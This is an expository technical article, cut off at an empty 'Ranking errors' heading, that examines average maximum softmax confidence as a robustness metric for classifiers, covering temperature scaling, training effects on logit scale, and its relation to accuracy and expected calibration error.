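# Average Maximum Softmax Confidence as a Robustness Metric

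## What average confidence is, and what a robustness metric must show

Average maximum softmax confidence is the mean, over a set of inputs, of the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Computing the average requires running the classifier once on each input, but it doesn't require knowing the correct classes. This makes it an appealing measure of robustness, which is roughly how well a classifier performs when its inputs change. Whether it actually measures robustness depends on what affects the average and on which kind of robustness is meant.

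### From an input to an average

Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and bird. Given a photograph, it produces three raw scores, one per class, which researchers call logits. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{z_j(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}}$$

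Here $x$ is the input, $z_j(x)$ is the logit of class $j$, and $K$ is the number of classes. If the logits for cat, dog and bird are 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, here cat, and the confidence is the probability of that class, 0.844. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) writes the prediction as $\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_j z_j(x)$ and the confidence as $c(x) = \max_j p_j(x)$.

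These outputs have the form of probabilities because softmax makes them positive and makes them sum to one, but it does not guarantee that a classifier with a confidence of 0.844 is right 84.4% of the time. That requires calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and the observed frequency of correct predictions.

Average confidence over a set $D$ of inputs is then

$$\mathrm{AC}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_j p_j(x).$$

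The abbreviation AC comes from *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021). The same formula is called mean maximal confidence (MMC) in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), and AvgConf in some other papers.

Because the $K$ probabilities sum to one, the largest is at least $1/K$, which it equals when all the logits are equal. It approaches 1 as one logit becomes much larger than the rest. Average confidence therefore lies between 0.1 and 1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and between 0.001 and 1 on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes. Averages from different tasks are not directly comparable, because 0.5 means complete indecision in a two-class problem but a marked preference in a thousand-class one.

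The table works through five photographs.

| Photograph | True class | Logits (cat, dog, bird) | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 4, 2, 1 | cat | 0.844 |
| 2 | dog | 0, 3, 0 | dog | 0.909 |
| 3 | bird | 1, 1, 2 | bird | 0.576 |
| 4 | cat | 2, 3, 0 | dog | 0.705 |
| 5 | bird | 5, 1, 0 | cat | 0.976 |

The five confidences add up to 4.010, so the average confidence is 0.802. Accuracy is the share of inputs whose predicted class matches the true class, here three out of five, or 0.60. The fifth photograph, a bird that the classifier labels a cat, adds the most to the average. Without the column of true classes, the average would still be 0.802, but we could not calculate the accuracy.

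### What can change, and what counts as withstanding it

Inputs can change in several ways. A corruption is damage that a program adds to an existing input, such as noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy JPEG compression in a photograph. In a natural shift, the data is unaltered but was collected in a different way or place, such as X-rays from a new hospital. An out-of-distribution input belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on, like a handwritten 7 shown to the animal classifier. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error, usually with a limit on the size of the change so that a person would barely notice it.

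It matters which of these a study used. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) likewise treats corruption benchmarks, re-collected test sets and deployment data as measuring different changes.

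"Robustness" is an equally loose term. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) defines it as the ability to generalise to new data and to resist transformations, noise, errors and attacks. This definition covers at least three separate measurements.

The commonest is plain accuracy on shifted data. For corruptions, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) gives the formula

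$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[ P_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big) \right],$$

which amounts to drawing a corruption $c$ from a list $C$, applying it to an input $x$, and asking how often the classifier $f$ still gives the true label $y$. The list in that paper holds 19 corruptions at five severities. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) divides accuracy on the changed data by accuracy on the clean data, and this step can reverse a ranking. Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. One falls from 0.80 to 0.75 under a shift, the other from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is still ahead on the shifted data, but it has kept only 84% of its accuracy against the first model's 94%. Taori and colleagues call the first one more robust, and they build on the example to define effective robustness, accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's source accuracy would lead one to expect.

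Security researchers usually want the worst case instead. An input then counts in the model's favour only if no permitted alteration makes the prediction wrong:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Nobody can try every alteration of a photograph, so researchers run an attack algorithm and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might have caused more errors. A less strict measure is the probability that the model stays correct within a range of perturbations. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls this probabilistic robustness and notes that the estimate depends on a proper assumption about how the perturbations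 are distributed.

Stability measures whether a model's output stays the same when its input changes. Kalita and Singh apply six mild operations to each image (rotation, brightness, Gaussian noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) and record the fraction that leave the predicted class unchanged. *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) averages how far a model's predictions move when the inputs do, and notes that taking the largest movement instead would give a worst-case measure. Like average confidence, stability needs no labels and so can't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. A classifier that labels the fifth photograph a cat under every rotation and blur gets the maximum stability score on it, whether or not it shows a cat. On a retinal imaging task, Kalita and Singh found models with many predictions that were stable and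 wrong.

### High is good, or low is good

Two groups of researchers have put the same average to work and read it in opposite directions.

Guillory and colleagues try to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data, such as an X-ray classifier's accuracy on images from a new hospital. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence on those images would equal its accuracy, so a high average would be good news. Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, and Guillory and colleagues found that the raw average overestimated accuracy on shifted data, but a higher average is still read as a sign of better performance.

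Hein and colleagues train a network on one set of images and then compute its average confidence on sets that contain none of its classes. No answer the network can give is correct, so their results table marks lower values as better, with $1/K$ the best possible. An ordinary network they trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which they count as a failure. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) also starts from the premise that a network should give low confidence to inputs its training data do not explain well.

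The two readings are consistent, because in both cases confidence should match the chance of being right, and that chance is zero when an animal classifier is given a house number. But interpreting the average requires knowing what the inputs are, which the average does not show. An average of 0.80 on an unlabelled batch is mildly reassuring if the batch contains animals and alarming if it contains house numbers.

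Low average confidence can also be read as good on adversarial inputs. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) lists the average confidence in the incorrect class among its measures of an attack. A successful attack makes the model predict the incorrect class, so over successful attacks this measure is the same as average confidence, and a high value is good for the attacker.

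### Who uses it as a robustness score

No paper or tool appears to propose plain average confidence over all inputs, with higher values counted as better, as a measure of robustness, but several come close. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) lists mean confidence among its metrics of "performance and robustness", though on ordinary data it averages only over correctly classified inputs. On CIFAR-10, mean confidence was 0.98 for a standard network and 0.93 and 0.57 for two networks trained to resist attack, so ranking by this metric would put the undefended network first.

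*Results of the Robustness Evaluation*, a software report from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, is a closer match. It averages the difference between the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up, and calls the result prediction stability. It treats high stability as a sign of robustness when the model's overall performance is also good. With two classes, the difference is an exact function of confidence, $2c - 1$. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.9, it must lie between 0.80 and 0.89, so the difference closely tracks confidence when confidence is high. The report describes prediction stability as a measure of how much it takes to change the predicted class, but the calculation never alters an input to see whether the class changes.

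Fraunhofer IKS does split prediction stability by correctness. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 0.83, stability is 0.85 on correct predictions and 0.44 on incorrect ones. According to the report, the second figure should be low. Pooling the two would give about 0.78, and a reader couldn't tell whether a rise in that number came from greater stability on correct predictions or on incorrect ones. However, the split requires labels, and with labels one can measure accuracy directly.

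Other robustness work also limits the role of confidence. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) measures how a defence changes a model's confidence, but only on inputs that the model classifies correctly both with and without the defence. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a robustness score for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, and the score rewards confidence only in combination with correctness. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) records mean confidence over whole attacked test sets, for a large family of network designs, as one item in a dataset. *Beyond Accuracy*, which scores image classifiers on several qualities, uses average confidence per class to measure fairness, while its robustness scores are all ratios of accuracies.

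People mostly make this proposal implicitly, by treating a high average as a sign of a robust model or a drop under noise as a sign of a fragile one. This is partly reasonable, since a prediction looks hard to overturn when the runner-up is far behind, and one would expect lower confidence on unfamiliar data. For single inputs, though, *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) found no strong correlation in general between softmax probability and average-case robustness, the chance that a prediction survives random noise around the input. It compared the two on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in a hundred classes). The correlation grew as the models became more robust, so confidence may be informative for some ways of training and not for others.

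### The test

A robustness score should rise when behaviour under change improves, and it should not rise otherwise.

The second half is harder for average confidence to meet. Suppose the five photographs in the table are shifted data, and an engineer modifies the classifier so that its dog logit for the fourth photograph, which shows a cat, increases from 3 to 5. Confidence in that mistake rises from 0.705 to 0.946, and the average from 0.802 to 0.850. The classifier has not improved, because every predicted class is unchanged and accuracy on the shifted data is still 0.60.

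The definition of improvement must depend on the kind of change in the inputs. For corruptions and natural shifts, improvement means more correct predictions. For adversarial inputs, it means more predictions that stay correct whatever the attacker does within the budget. For out-of-distribution inputs, no prediction can be correct, so improvement means lower confidence or a refusal to answer. A score that counts high confidence as good therefore treats worse behavior on these inputs as better.

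Passing on a handful of models would not be enough either. Models that do better on clean data tend to do better on shifted data too, so almost anything that correlates with clean accuracy will also correlate with accuracy under shift. Kalita and Singh conclude that any score computed on clean data and offered as a forecast of behaviour under shift must predict that behaviour better than clean accuracy does, not just correlate with robustness.

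## How the scale of the logits sets average confidence

The engineer who raised one logit for the fourth photograph could have raised the average much further by multiplying every logit by the same number greater than one. This would have changed all five confidences without changing any predicted class. Average confidence therefore depends on the overall scale of the logits, while accuracy does not, and ordinary decisions about how to train a classifier change that scale.

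### The proof

Multiply all the logits for an input by a positive number $b$. Researchers usually describe this as dividing by a temperature $T = 1/b$. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted class stays the same, and so does accuracy. The confidence becomes

$$p_{\max}(b) = \frac{e^{b z_{\max}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{b z_k}}, \qquad \log p_{\max}(b) = b\, z_{\max} - \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{b z_k}.$$

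Differentiating the logarithm with respect to $b$ gives

$$\frac{d}{db}\log p_{\max}(b) = z_{\max} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(b)\, z_k.$$

The sum on the right is the mean of the logits, weighted by their softmax probabilities. This mean cannot exceed the largest logit, so the derivative is never negative, and it is zero only if all the logits are equal. Otherwise, a larger $b$ means higher confidence. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) obtains the same derivative of the logarithm of the softmax denominator from a standard result in statistical physics, where $b$ is an inverse temperature.

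As $b$ approaches zero, all the scaled logits approach zero and confidence falls towards $1/K$. As $b$ grows, confidence approaches 1 if one class alone has the largest logit, or 1/2 if two classes tie for it. The average over a test set follows the same pattern and changes continuously with $b$, so if there are no ties, adjusting $b$ can produce any average strictly between $1/K$ and 1 without changing accuracy.

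The table shows how temperature changes the confidence on an input with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the average confidence over the five photographs.

| Temperature | $b$ | Confidence for logits (2, 1, 0) | Average confidence, five photographs | Accuracy, five photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.628 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.802 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.928 | 0.60 |

Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each output probability to the power $b$ and dividing by the new total has the same effect as multiplying the logits by $b$, so rescaling doesn't require access to the logits. Anyone who can post-process a classifier's outputs can therefore choose its average confidence, which is a serious weakness in a score that people might use to compare products.

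The fall in average confidence when the inputs change also depends on temperature, so measuring the fall instead of the level doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose noise changes the logits of the first photograph from (4, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 0). Confidence drops by 0.18 at temperature 1, by 0.12 at temperature 2 and by 0.11 at temperature 0.5. At very high or very low temperatures the drop disappears, because confidence before and after the change approaches the same limit. Replacing confidence with entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, doesn't help either, since Mattei and Loureiro prove that entropy also moves in one direction as the temperature rises.

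They also prove a kind of converse. Rescaling the logits by changing the temperature is the only linear transformation that leaves the predicted class unchanged for every possible input, apart from adding the same number to every logit, which softmax cancels.

The input can also affect the scale of the logits. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) multiplied all the pixel values of one ImageNet photograph by 0.7 and by 1.3. The confidence of VGG-16, an older image classifier, was 0.879 for the dimmed version, 0.925 for the original and 0.969 for the brightened one. Larger pixel values tend to produce larger values in each layer, and so larger logits. This is only one photograph, and the paper's broader claim that an input with larger values always gets higher confidence is plausible at most for scaled copies of the same image. Still, the result suggests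 that a change in exposure alone could raise a test set's average confidence.

### Four versions of one network

Kalita and Singh show how logit scale affects a ranking. They took a small image network, ResNet-20, and retrained only its head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into logits. One head received full training on CIFAR-10 and another only 50 steps. Two more used dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, at rates of 0.5 and 0.9. Engineers normally disable dropout before testing, but Kalita and Singh left it on. The table gives means over three runs, with label stability under their six mild image changes in the last column.

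| Head | Accuracy | Average confidence | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.943 |
| Dropout 0.5 at test time | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.819 |
| 50 training steps | 0.793 | 0.255 | 0.909 |
| Dropout 0.9 at test time | 0.429 | 0.508 | 0.249 |

Among the three heads other than the milder dropout head, the head with 50 steps is second in accuracy but last in average confidence, below a head that is wrong on most images. The 50-step head keeps 91% of its labels under mild changes, compared with 25% for that head. Average confidence therefore ranks the less accurate and less stable of the two higher.

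The likely reason is that 50 steps are enough to point the logits in roughly the right direction but not to make them large. By the proof above, multiplying the logits by some factor $b$ would raise this head's average confidence from 0.255 to 0.963 without changing any predictions. The heavy dropout does a different kind of damage, because it changes the predictions.

These heads are artificial, and the test images are clean or only mildly altered, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such reversals occur among classifiers in use. But Kalita and Singh's collection of 13 ordinary models, all trained with the same recipe, also included one with an under-trained head. In both cases the stability scores looked normal, and only comparing confidence with accuracy, which requires labels, revealed the problem.

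### Training choices that change the scale

Length of training affects the scale of the logits through the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Once the network classifies a training example correctly, the true class has the largest logit, so scaling up the logits lowers the loss on that example. Training therefore tends to keep enlarging the logits even after it has stopped correcting mistakes. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that the norm of the logits, their length as a vector, kept increasing while a network trained on CIFAR-10. Holding the norm constant during training reduced confidence on one sample CIFAR-10 image from 1.0 to 0.66 while maintaining accuracy on the dataset.

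In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 200 epochs, or passes over the training data, and tracked its expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. It was lowest at about epoch 60, after which accuracy improved only slightly while ECE rose. On the images the network had been unsure about at epoch 60, average confidence climbed until it approached the level of the easy images. ECE also rose when they fine-tuned a language model, Llama3-8B, on multiple-choice questions. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that a single epoch of fine-tuning can change calibration considerably.

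Early stopping does not fully solve the problem. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller et al., 2025) splits a network's loss into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how poorly the outputs distinguish the classes. The two errors reached their minima at different epochs, so a network may distinguish the classes best at one epoch and have its most accurate confidence at another.

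Label smoothing limits the logits by changing the target. In ordinary training, the target probability for the true class is 1, which finite logits can't reach. Label smoothing takes a small part of that probability and divides it equally among all classes. With ten classes and 10% to divide, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each other class. A logit margin of about 4.5 produces these probabilities, and a larger margin increases the loss. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the added share is the same for every example, however clear or ambiguous.

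Xie and colleagues found that label smoothing left ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 almost unchanged (76.75% without it, 76.77% with it) but reduced its ECE from 9.19 to 3.96 percentage points. The difference between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE, so the smoothed network's average confidence was at most about 0.81. If the ordinary network was over-confident at every confidence level, its average was about 0.86. A ranking by average confidence would then place the ordinary network higher, even though the two were almost equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing slightly increased ECE, from 3.36 to 3.74 points, so it does not reliably bring confidence closer to accuracy.

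Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for cat. The proportion is random, and a parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the blends tend to be. At $\alpha = 1$ every proportion is equally likely and the larger share averages 0.75, so the largest target is often well below 1. Mixup can therefore make the network under-confident. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) examines this effect at several values of $\alpha$.

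Weight decay penalizes large values of a network's weights, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. In logistic regression, which amounts to a single-layer network, halving all the weights and any constant terms halves the logits, so a stronger penalty tends to lower confidence. Berta and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression with many input variables, the penalty strength that gives the lowest calibration error differs from the one that best distinguishes the classes. The relationship is less direct in a deep network, because a later layer can compensate for small weights in an earlier one.

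The evidence on model size has changed direction over time. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites several studies in which deeper networks were more over-confident than shallow ones. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) notes that researchers had judged the networks of 2017 poorly calibrated and those of 2021 well calibrated, and that what people meant by a deep neural network had changed in between. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer ImageNet models were systematically under-confident on ordinary test images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer.

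If ConvNeXt is under-confident at every level, these figures imply another reversed ranking, in which the less accurate model has the higher average confidence. ConvNeXt's average would be 0.862 minus 0.094, or 0.768. The Vision Transformer's average is within 0.038 of its accuracy, so it is at least 0.780. Size alone can't explain this, because the newer models also differ in design, initial training data and regularisation (techniques such as label smoothing, mixup and weight decay). People comparing models have no fixed correction to apply for size or age.

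### The number of classes

The minimum of $1/K$ is only part of the effect of the number of classes. Every additional class contributes to the denominator of the softmax, so the same logit margin gives less confidence when there are more classes. If the largest logit exceeds all the others by $m$, and the others are equal, then

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-m}}.$$

If the top logit exceeds the others by a margin of 5 and the others are all equal, confidence is 0.993 with two classes, 0.943 with ten, 0.600 with a hundred and 0.129 with a thousand. Real classifiers rarely give all the other classes equal logits, and training on a thousand classes can produce larger margins, which can offset this effect. But two classifiers with the same margins and different numbers of classes can still have very different average confidence.

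If the norm of the logits is fixed, the number of classes also limits confidence. Wei and colleagues prove that, for a norm of $1/\tau$, the loss cannot fall below $\log\left(1 + (K-1)e^{-2/\tau}\right)$. For ten classes and a norm of 1, this limit is 0.797, so confidence cannot exceed 0.45 even on a perfectly classified image. They therefore used much larger norms, setting $\tau$ to 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

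Restricting the set of labels also changes the average, and the direction depends on the method. Some shifted versions of ImageNet contain only part of its thousand classes. To compare averages across such datasets, Guillory and colleagues take the model's largest output probability among the classes that the source and shifted data share. This can only lower confidence or leave it unchanged. Applying softmax again to the remaining logits instead raises confidence whenever the top class is among those kept.

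The first photograph has probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for bird. If we remove dog from the list, the first method still gives 0.844, while the second gives 0.953. If we remove cat instead, the first gives 0.114 and the second 0.731. A comparison between two datasets is meaningful only if it uses the same classes and method for both.

### Putting models on a common scale

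Adjusting every model to a common scale before comparing them is good practice and may avoid these problems. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) reports a similar argument from earlier work on calibration, that researchers should compare models only after simple adjustments such as temperature scaling, because a model that looks worse may be easy to fix. But these adjustments need labels, and average confidence adds less once they have been made.

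The usual adjustment fits one temperature per model on labelled source data. Mattei and Loureiro discuss choosing the temperature so that average confidence equals accuracy. Ranking models by average confidence on the fitting data is then the same as ranking them by accuracy, so average confidence can add information only on other data. The more common method, which minimises cross-entropy, usually brings average confidence closer to accuracy but doesn't guarantee that they are equal.

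Fitting the temperature can fail if the model makes no mistakes on the labelled set, perhaps because the set is small. Cross-entropy then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and every confidence approaches 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard, but this would prevent correcting under-confident models such as ConvNeXt, which need a temperature below 1.

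Giving all the models the same average confidence on source data, say 0.8, would require no labels. However, a model with an accuracy of 0.9 would then have the same average confidence as one with an accuracy of 0.6, and the choice of 0.8 would affect how much each model's average moved under a shift.

Dividing each input's logits by their norm also removes differences in scale. Cattelan and Silva tried this on 84 ImageNet classifiers, first subtracting the mean logit and then tuning the type of norm on labelled data. They wanted to improve selective classification, in which a model may decline the inputs it is least confident about. For one highly accurate model, EfficientNet-V2-XL, confidence originally separated right from wrong answers so poorly that the error rate stayed above 5% however many inputs the model declined. After the adjustment, it could reach 2% while answering 55.3% of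 the inputs. Across all the classifiers, accuracy then almost entirely determined performance at selective classification. Cattelan and Silva measured how well confidence ranks a model's inputs, not average confidence, but their result also suggests that much of the apparent difference between models' confidence comes from differences in scale that can be corrected.

The greatest difficulty is that a scale that suits the source data may not suit the shifted data. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked very well on ordinary ImageNet images, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But on heavily corrupted images, it raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer models, by 0.018 at the second-highest severity and by 0.034 at the highest, relative to the unscaled model. EVA's original under-confidence had partly offset the tendency of confidence to exceed accuracy under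 corruption, and temperature scaling removed that offset. A fair common scale for shifted data would therefore require either labels from that data, which would let us measure accuracy directly, or a reason to believe that the source temperature still applies.

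## How average confidence differs from accuracy and from calibration error

Even when classifiers are on a common scale, average confidence pools the inputs a classifier gets right with those it gets wrong, so classifiers that behave very differently can have the same average. Separating the two groups makes it clearer how average confidence relates to accuracy and to calibration.

### Right and wrong answers in one average

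Let $a$ be the accuracy on a test set, $\bar c_{\text{right}}$ the mean confidence of the correct predictions and $\bar c_{\text{wrong}}$ the mean confidence of the incorrect ones. Then

$$\mathrm{AC} = a\,\bar c_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\bar c_{\text{wrong}}.$$

This is the usual rule for combining the means of two groups. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) use it in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* to relate over-confidence to calibration. For the five photographs, mean confidence is 0.776 on the three correct predictions and 0.84 on the two errors. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives the average of 0.802 again.

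Suppose two models, A and B, are each right on 80% of their inputs, with a mean confidence of 0.95 when they are right. When they are wrong, A's mean confidence is 0.70 and B's is 0.40. Average confidence is then 0.90 for A and 0.84 for B. A scores higher only because it is more confident in its mistakes, and most users would prefer B.

The identity also shows how much average confidence changes with accuracy. If the two group means stay fixed, each extra percentage point of accuracy changes the average by $\bar c_{\text{right}} - \bar c_{\text{wrong}}$ points. For A that is 0.25 points, so A could lose 20 points of accuracy while its average confidence fell by only 5, from 0.90 to 0.85. For the five photographs the difference is negative, so higher accuracy with the same group means would lower the average.

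When the inputs change, the group means usually change too. Suppose noise reduces A's mean confidence to 0.85 on correct predictions and 0.60 on wrong ones, but changes none of the predictions. The average drops from 0.90 to 0.80 with no loss of accuracy. Or suppose noise cuts A's accuracy to 0.60 and raises its mean confidence on wrong predictions to 0.825. The average is still 0.90, although A gets twice as many inputs wrong.

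Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the identity gives the confidence gap:

$$\mathrm{AC} - a = (1-a)\,\bar c_{\text{wrong}} - a\,(1-\bar c_{\text{right}}).$$

The first term is the model's confidence in its errors, and the second is how far its confidence falls below 1 on its correct answers. The gap is 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10 for A and 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04 for B. A gap of zero means only that the two terms are equal.

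Requiring mean confidence in errors to be as low as possible is too strict, as an example from Wenger and colleagues shows. Suppose the inputs are ambiguous, so that even with perfect knowledge the most likely class is correct only 75% of the time. An ideal classifier then has a confidence of 0.75 on every input, including the quarter that it gets wrong. It cannot lower its confidence in those errors without also lowering its confidence in correct answers, because nothing distinguishes the two kinds of input.

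### Calibration and the confidence gap

Calibration makes this idea of an appropriate confidence exact. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat y = y \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } [0,1],$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $c$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, we should expect 80 to be correct, and the same must hold at every other level of confidence that the model uses.

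If a model is perfectly calibrated, a fraction $p$ of its predictions with confidence $p$ are correct. Averaging over all inputs then shows that its average confidence equals its accuracy. Guillory and colleagues therefore treat average confidence as a natural first estimate of accuracy on unlabelled data. But the model must be calibrated on that data, and the next section covers how calibration changes when the data shift.

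A model's average confidence can equal its accuracy even when the two differ at every confidence level. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on half of its inputs and 0.5 on the other half, and is right on 70% of each half. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, but its confidence is 0.2 too high on the first half and 0.2 too low on the second.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error measures these discrepancies without letting them cancel across levels. Since few inputs share exactly the same confidence, researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals, called bins, and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence. If $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions, then

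$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the accuracy in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence in it. According to *Beyond ECE* (2026), researchers usually take 15 bins of equal width. In the example with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, each half of the inputs contributes 0.5 × 0.2, so ECE is 0.2 while the confidence gap is zero.

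The absolute confidence gap can never be larger than ECE. Let $z_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is correct and 0 if not. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) writes ECE in terms of the difference between correctness and confidence, and in that form the proof takes one line:

$$|a - \mathrm{AC}| = \left|\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\overline{(z-c)}_m\right| \le \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\overline{(z-c)}_m\right| = \mathrm{ECE},$$

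where $\overline{(z-c)}_m$ is the mean of $z_i - c_i$ in bin $m$. The step in the middle is the triangle inequality, which says that the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal when no bin's error has the opposite sign to another's, for instance when the model is over-confident at every level. Wenger and colleagues prove the same bound without bins.

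A low ECE therefore guarantees that average confidence is close to accuracy on the same data, but a small gap between them does not mean that ECE is low. The gap is equal to ECE with a single bin, which is 0.202 for the five photographs. With five equal bins, ECE is 0.372 because the under-confidence on the third photograph no longer offsets the over-confidence on the others. With 15 bins, each photograph has its own bin and ECE rises to 0.470.

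Five inputs are far too few for a meaningful ECE, but the number of bins also affects ECE on real test sets. With 15 bins, most of a neural network's predictions often fall into the top one or two, and over-confidence and under-confidence within a bin still cancel out. Wenger and colleagues found that 15 bins understated the calibration error for some of their networks, so they used 100. More bins leave fewer inputs in each, which makes the accuracy within a bin noisier, so no single number of bins is ideal for every test set.

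ECE also has no sign, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that a nonzero value may come from a mixture of over-confidence and under-confidence. For two classes, *V-ECE* (2026) proves that calibration error divides exactly into an over-confident part and an under-confident part. It follows from the definitions that calibration error is the sum of the two parts and the confidence gap is their difference. In the cancelling example each part is 0.1, so the sum is 0.2 and the difference is zero. Readers can recover both parts from ECE and the signed gap, which is a good reason to report the gap alongside ECE.

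### Calibration error also moves with accuracy

ECE uses the true classes, unlike average confidence, but two models that assign confidence in the same way can still have different ECEs because one is more accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this with a model whose confidence is $q$ on every input. If its accuracy is $a$, its ECE is $|a - q|$. When $q$ is 0.9, a model with an accuracy of 0.8 has an ECE of 0.1, and one with an accuracy of 0.7 has an ECE of 0.2, although average confidence is 0.9 for both.

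A very accurate model with high confidence has little room for a large ECE, and the results that Guo and colleagues report fit this pattern. Their models had an ECE below 1% on two datasets, one of house numbers and one of news articles, compared with 4% to 10% on most others. The error rates on those two datasets were also low, at 2% and 3%, and the ratio of ECE to error was similar to that on the other datasets.

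Yang and colleagues tested how much differences in accuracy affect calibration rankings by comparing pairs of language models, such as a small and a large model from the same family. They equalized accuracy in two ways. The first kept only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered incorrectly, and the second weighted one model's right and wrong answers so that its accuracy matched the other's. In 30% of 120 cases, both adjustments reversed the ranking by raw expected calibration error (ECE). The confidences came from methods suited to language models, including asking the model to state a number, so the results do not carry over directly to softmax confidence.

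The weighting also works on average confidence. It changes the accuracy in the identity and leaves the two group means alone. Suppose model C has the same mean confidences as A, 0.95 when right and 0.70 when wrong, but an accuracy of 0.90. Its average confidence is 0.925. Weighting C to an accuracy of 0.80 lowers that average to 0.90, the same as A's. The weighting therefore separates a difference in accuracy from a difference in confidence, but it requires labels to determine which answers were right.

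### Ranking errors

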